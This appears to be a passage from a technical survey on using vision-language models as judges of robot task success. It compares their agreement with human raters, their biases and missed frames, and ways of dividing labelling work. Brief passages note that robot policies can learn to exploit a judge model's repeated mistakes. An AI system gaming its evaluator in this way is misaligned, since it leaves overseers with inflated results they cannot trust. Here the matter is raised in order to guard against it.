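Several other papers compare model judges with people on simpler questions. *OSCAR* (2026) asked GPT-5 whether real robots had succeeded, using 50 successes and 50 failures. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) had VLMs compare 80 pairs of robot videos, with ties allowed. *RoboWorM* (2026) asked VLMs to rate robot movement as good, medium or bad.

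| Question | Judge | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the simulated robot succeed? (*PROVE*) | GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 86% |
| The same question | GPT-6.1 Sol, writing conditions first | 97% |
| Did the real robot succeed? (*OSCAR*) | GPT-5 | 78% |
| Which run is better, without ties? (Wang and colleagues, R2S-Eval) | Average of eight VLMs | 83% and 92% in two sets |
| Which video is better, with ties? (*Remembering What Matters*) | Several VLMs | 66–78%, depending on the instructions |
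| How good is the movement? (*RoboWorM*) | Best VLM | 52% for two-armed robots, 59% for humanoids |

The rows use different videos and scoring methods, but models seem to do best on outcomes and worst on the quality of movement. The R2S-Eval row compares the models with the majority vote of three people, which is usually easier to match than one person's judgment. In the *PROVE* tests, two people agreed 95 percent of the time, so GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as a second person when it wrote down the conditions first.

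*PROVE* shows how much the judging procedure matters. VLM judges sometimes invent requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that was already open at the start. The method has the model write down the conditions for success from the starting scene and a generated picture of the goal before it receives the final camera frames. With a smaller model, also using the generated picture as evidence at that last stage lowered agreement from 97 to 90 percent, probably because the picture shows only one of several acceptable results.

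The simulator's own success checks matched human judgments in 69 percent of the same runs. For example, they accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee machine. A program with exact measurements can therefore be a worse judge than a VLM if its definition of success is incomplete.

### Which weaknesses change

Fatigue and boredom don't affect a model judge, and it can be cheap. PROVE-Lite, a small model trained on PROVE's verdicts, takes 0.27 seconds per run, and its verdicts match people's 91 percent of the time. Large commercial models cost more and are slower.

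A VLM's judgment can depend on the order of the videos, however. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of two videos in the R2S-Eval tests, the VLMs chose the same video in 91.5 percent of cases. They tended to choose the first video when the two were nearly tied. Random ordering keeps this bias from helping one policy overall, but some individual labels are still wrong.

Models only partly solve the problem of missed frames. A model processes every frame it receives, but it may receive only a few. If a program takes eight frames from a 15-second run, a collision that is visible for 0.2 seconds has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in any of them (8 × 0.2 / 15 = 0.11). A person who watches the whole video could notice it. Using more frames helps, but makes judgments slower and more expensive.

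A single camera limits models as much as it limits people. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer receives no information about contact forces or grasp stability, so it may miss failures caused by either until something visible happens. Some of PROVE's remaining errors involve hidden contacts and gaps of a few millimeters.

VLM judges add a new danger because one model may make the same mistake every time a similar scene appears, whereas different people's careless mistakes partly cancel out. A policy can then learn to produce the scenes that the model misjudges, as the robots that fooled VLMs did.

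### Dividing the work

A small model can label the clear pairs and leave the doubtful ones to people. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to score each frame by how closely it matches the goal sentence, and prefers the clip with the higher total. The method then computes how likely that answer is under the current reward model. It keeps likely answers, reverses very unlikely ones and sends a selection of those in between to a person or a large VLM. In simulated arm tasks, it achieved the same performance with 50 to 80 percent fewer answers from the person or large VLM.

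Nobody checks the confident labels, which is the method's weak point. If the small model and the reward model both mistake a covered object for a held one, the pair never reaches a person. A team should audit a random sample of the confident labels. Suppose a model is confident about 700 of 1,000 pairs. A person labels the other 300 and checks 70 of the confident ones, so they judge 370 pairs instead of 1,000. If 7 of the 70 are wrong, the error rate among the confident labels is probably between 5 and 19 percent. Without a second camera or a sensor reading, the auditor will miss the covered object too.

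The VLM in Wu and colleagues' SPEAR may give no answer for some pairs, so the program predicts which pairs the VLM can judge and favors the informative ones among them. This saves queries, but the skipped pairs may include close calls that matter to a user. A team could send some of the skipped pairs to people.

People can also settle disagreements between two automatic judges. In the *PROVE* tests, PROVE's verdicts differed from the simulator's checks on 8,677 of 26,000 runs by four robot policies. Annotators reviewed only those 8,677 runs, without knowing which judge had given which verdict, and agreed with PROVE 95 percent of the time. One policy fell from second place to last under PROVE's verdicts. Reviewing only the disagreements misses errors that both judges make.

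When people have very little time, they can mark events instead of comparing clips. For each real-robot task, Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward with five successful and five flawed runs, and marking the events took about a minute. Learning preferences, such as how to weigh speed against gentleness, still requires comparisons from the people who will use the robot, ideally between attempts that a model has already judged successful.

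People should also judge the finished policy, especially if it was trained on a model's judgments. Training on PROVE-Lite's scores raised success on 15 simulated tasks from 50 to 57 percent, compared with 52 percent for training on the simulator's checks. But PROVE judged those final runs, and PROVE-Lite had learned from PROVE's labels. If both models make the same mistake, a policy that exploits it would count as an improvement.
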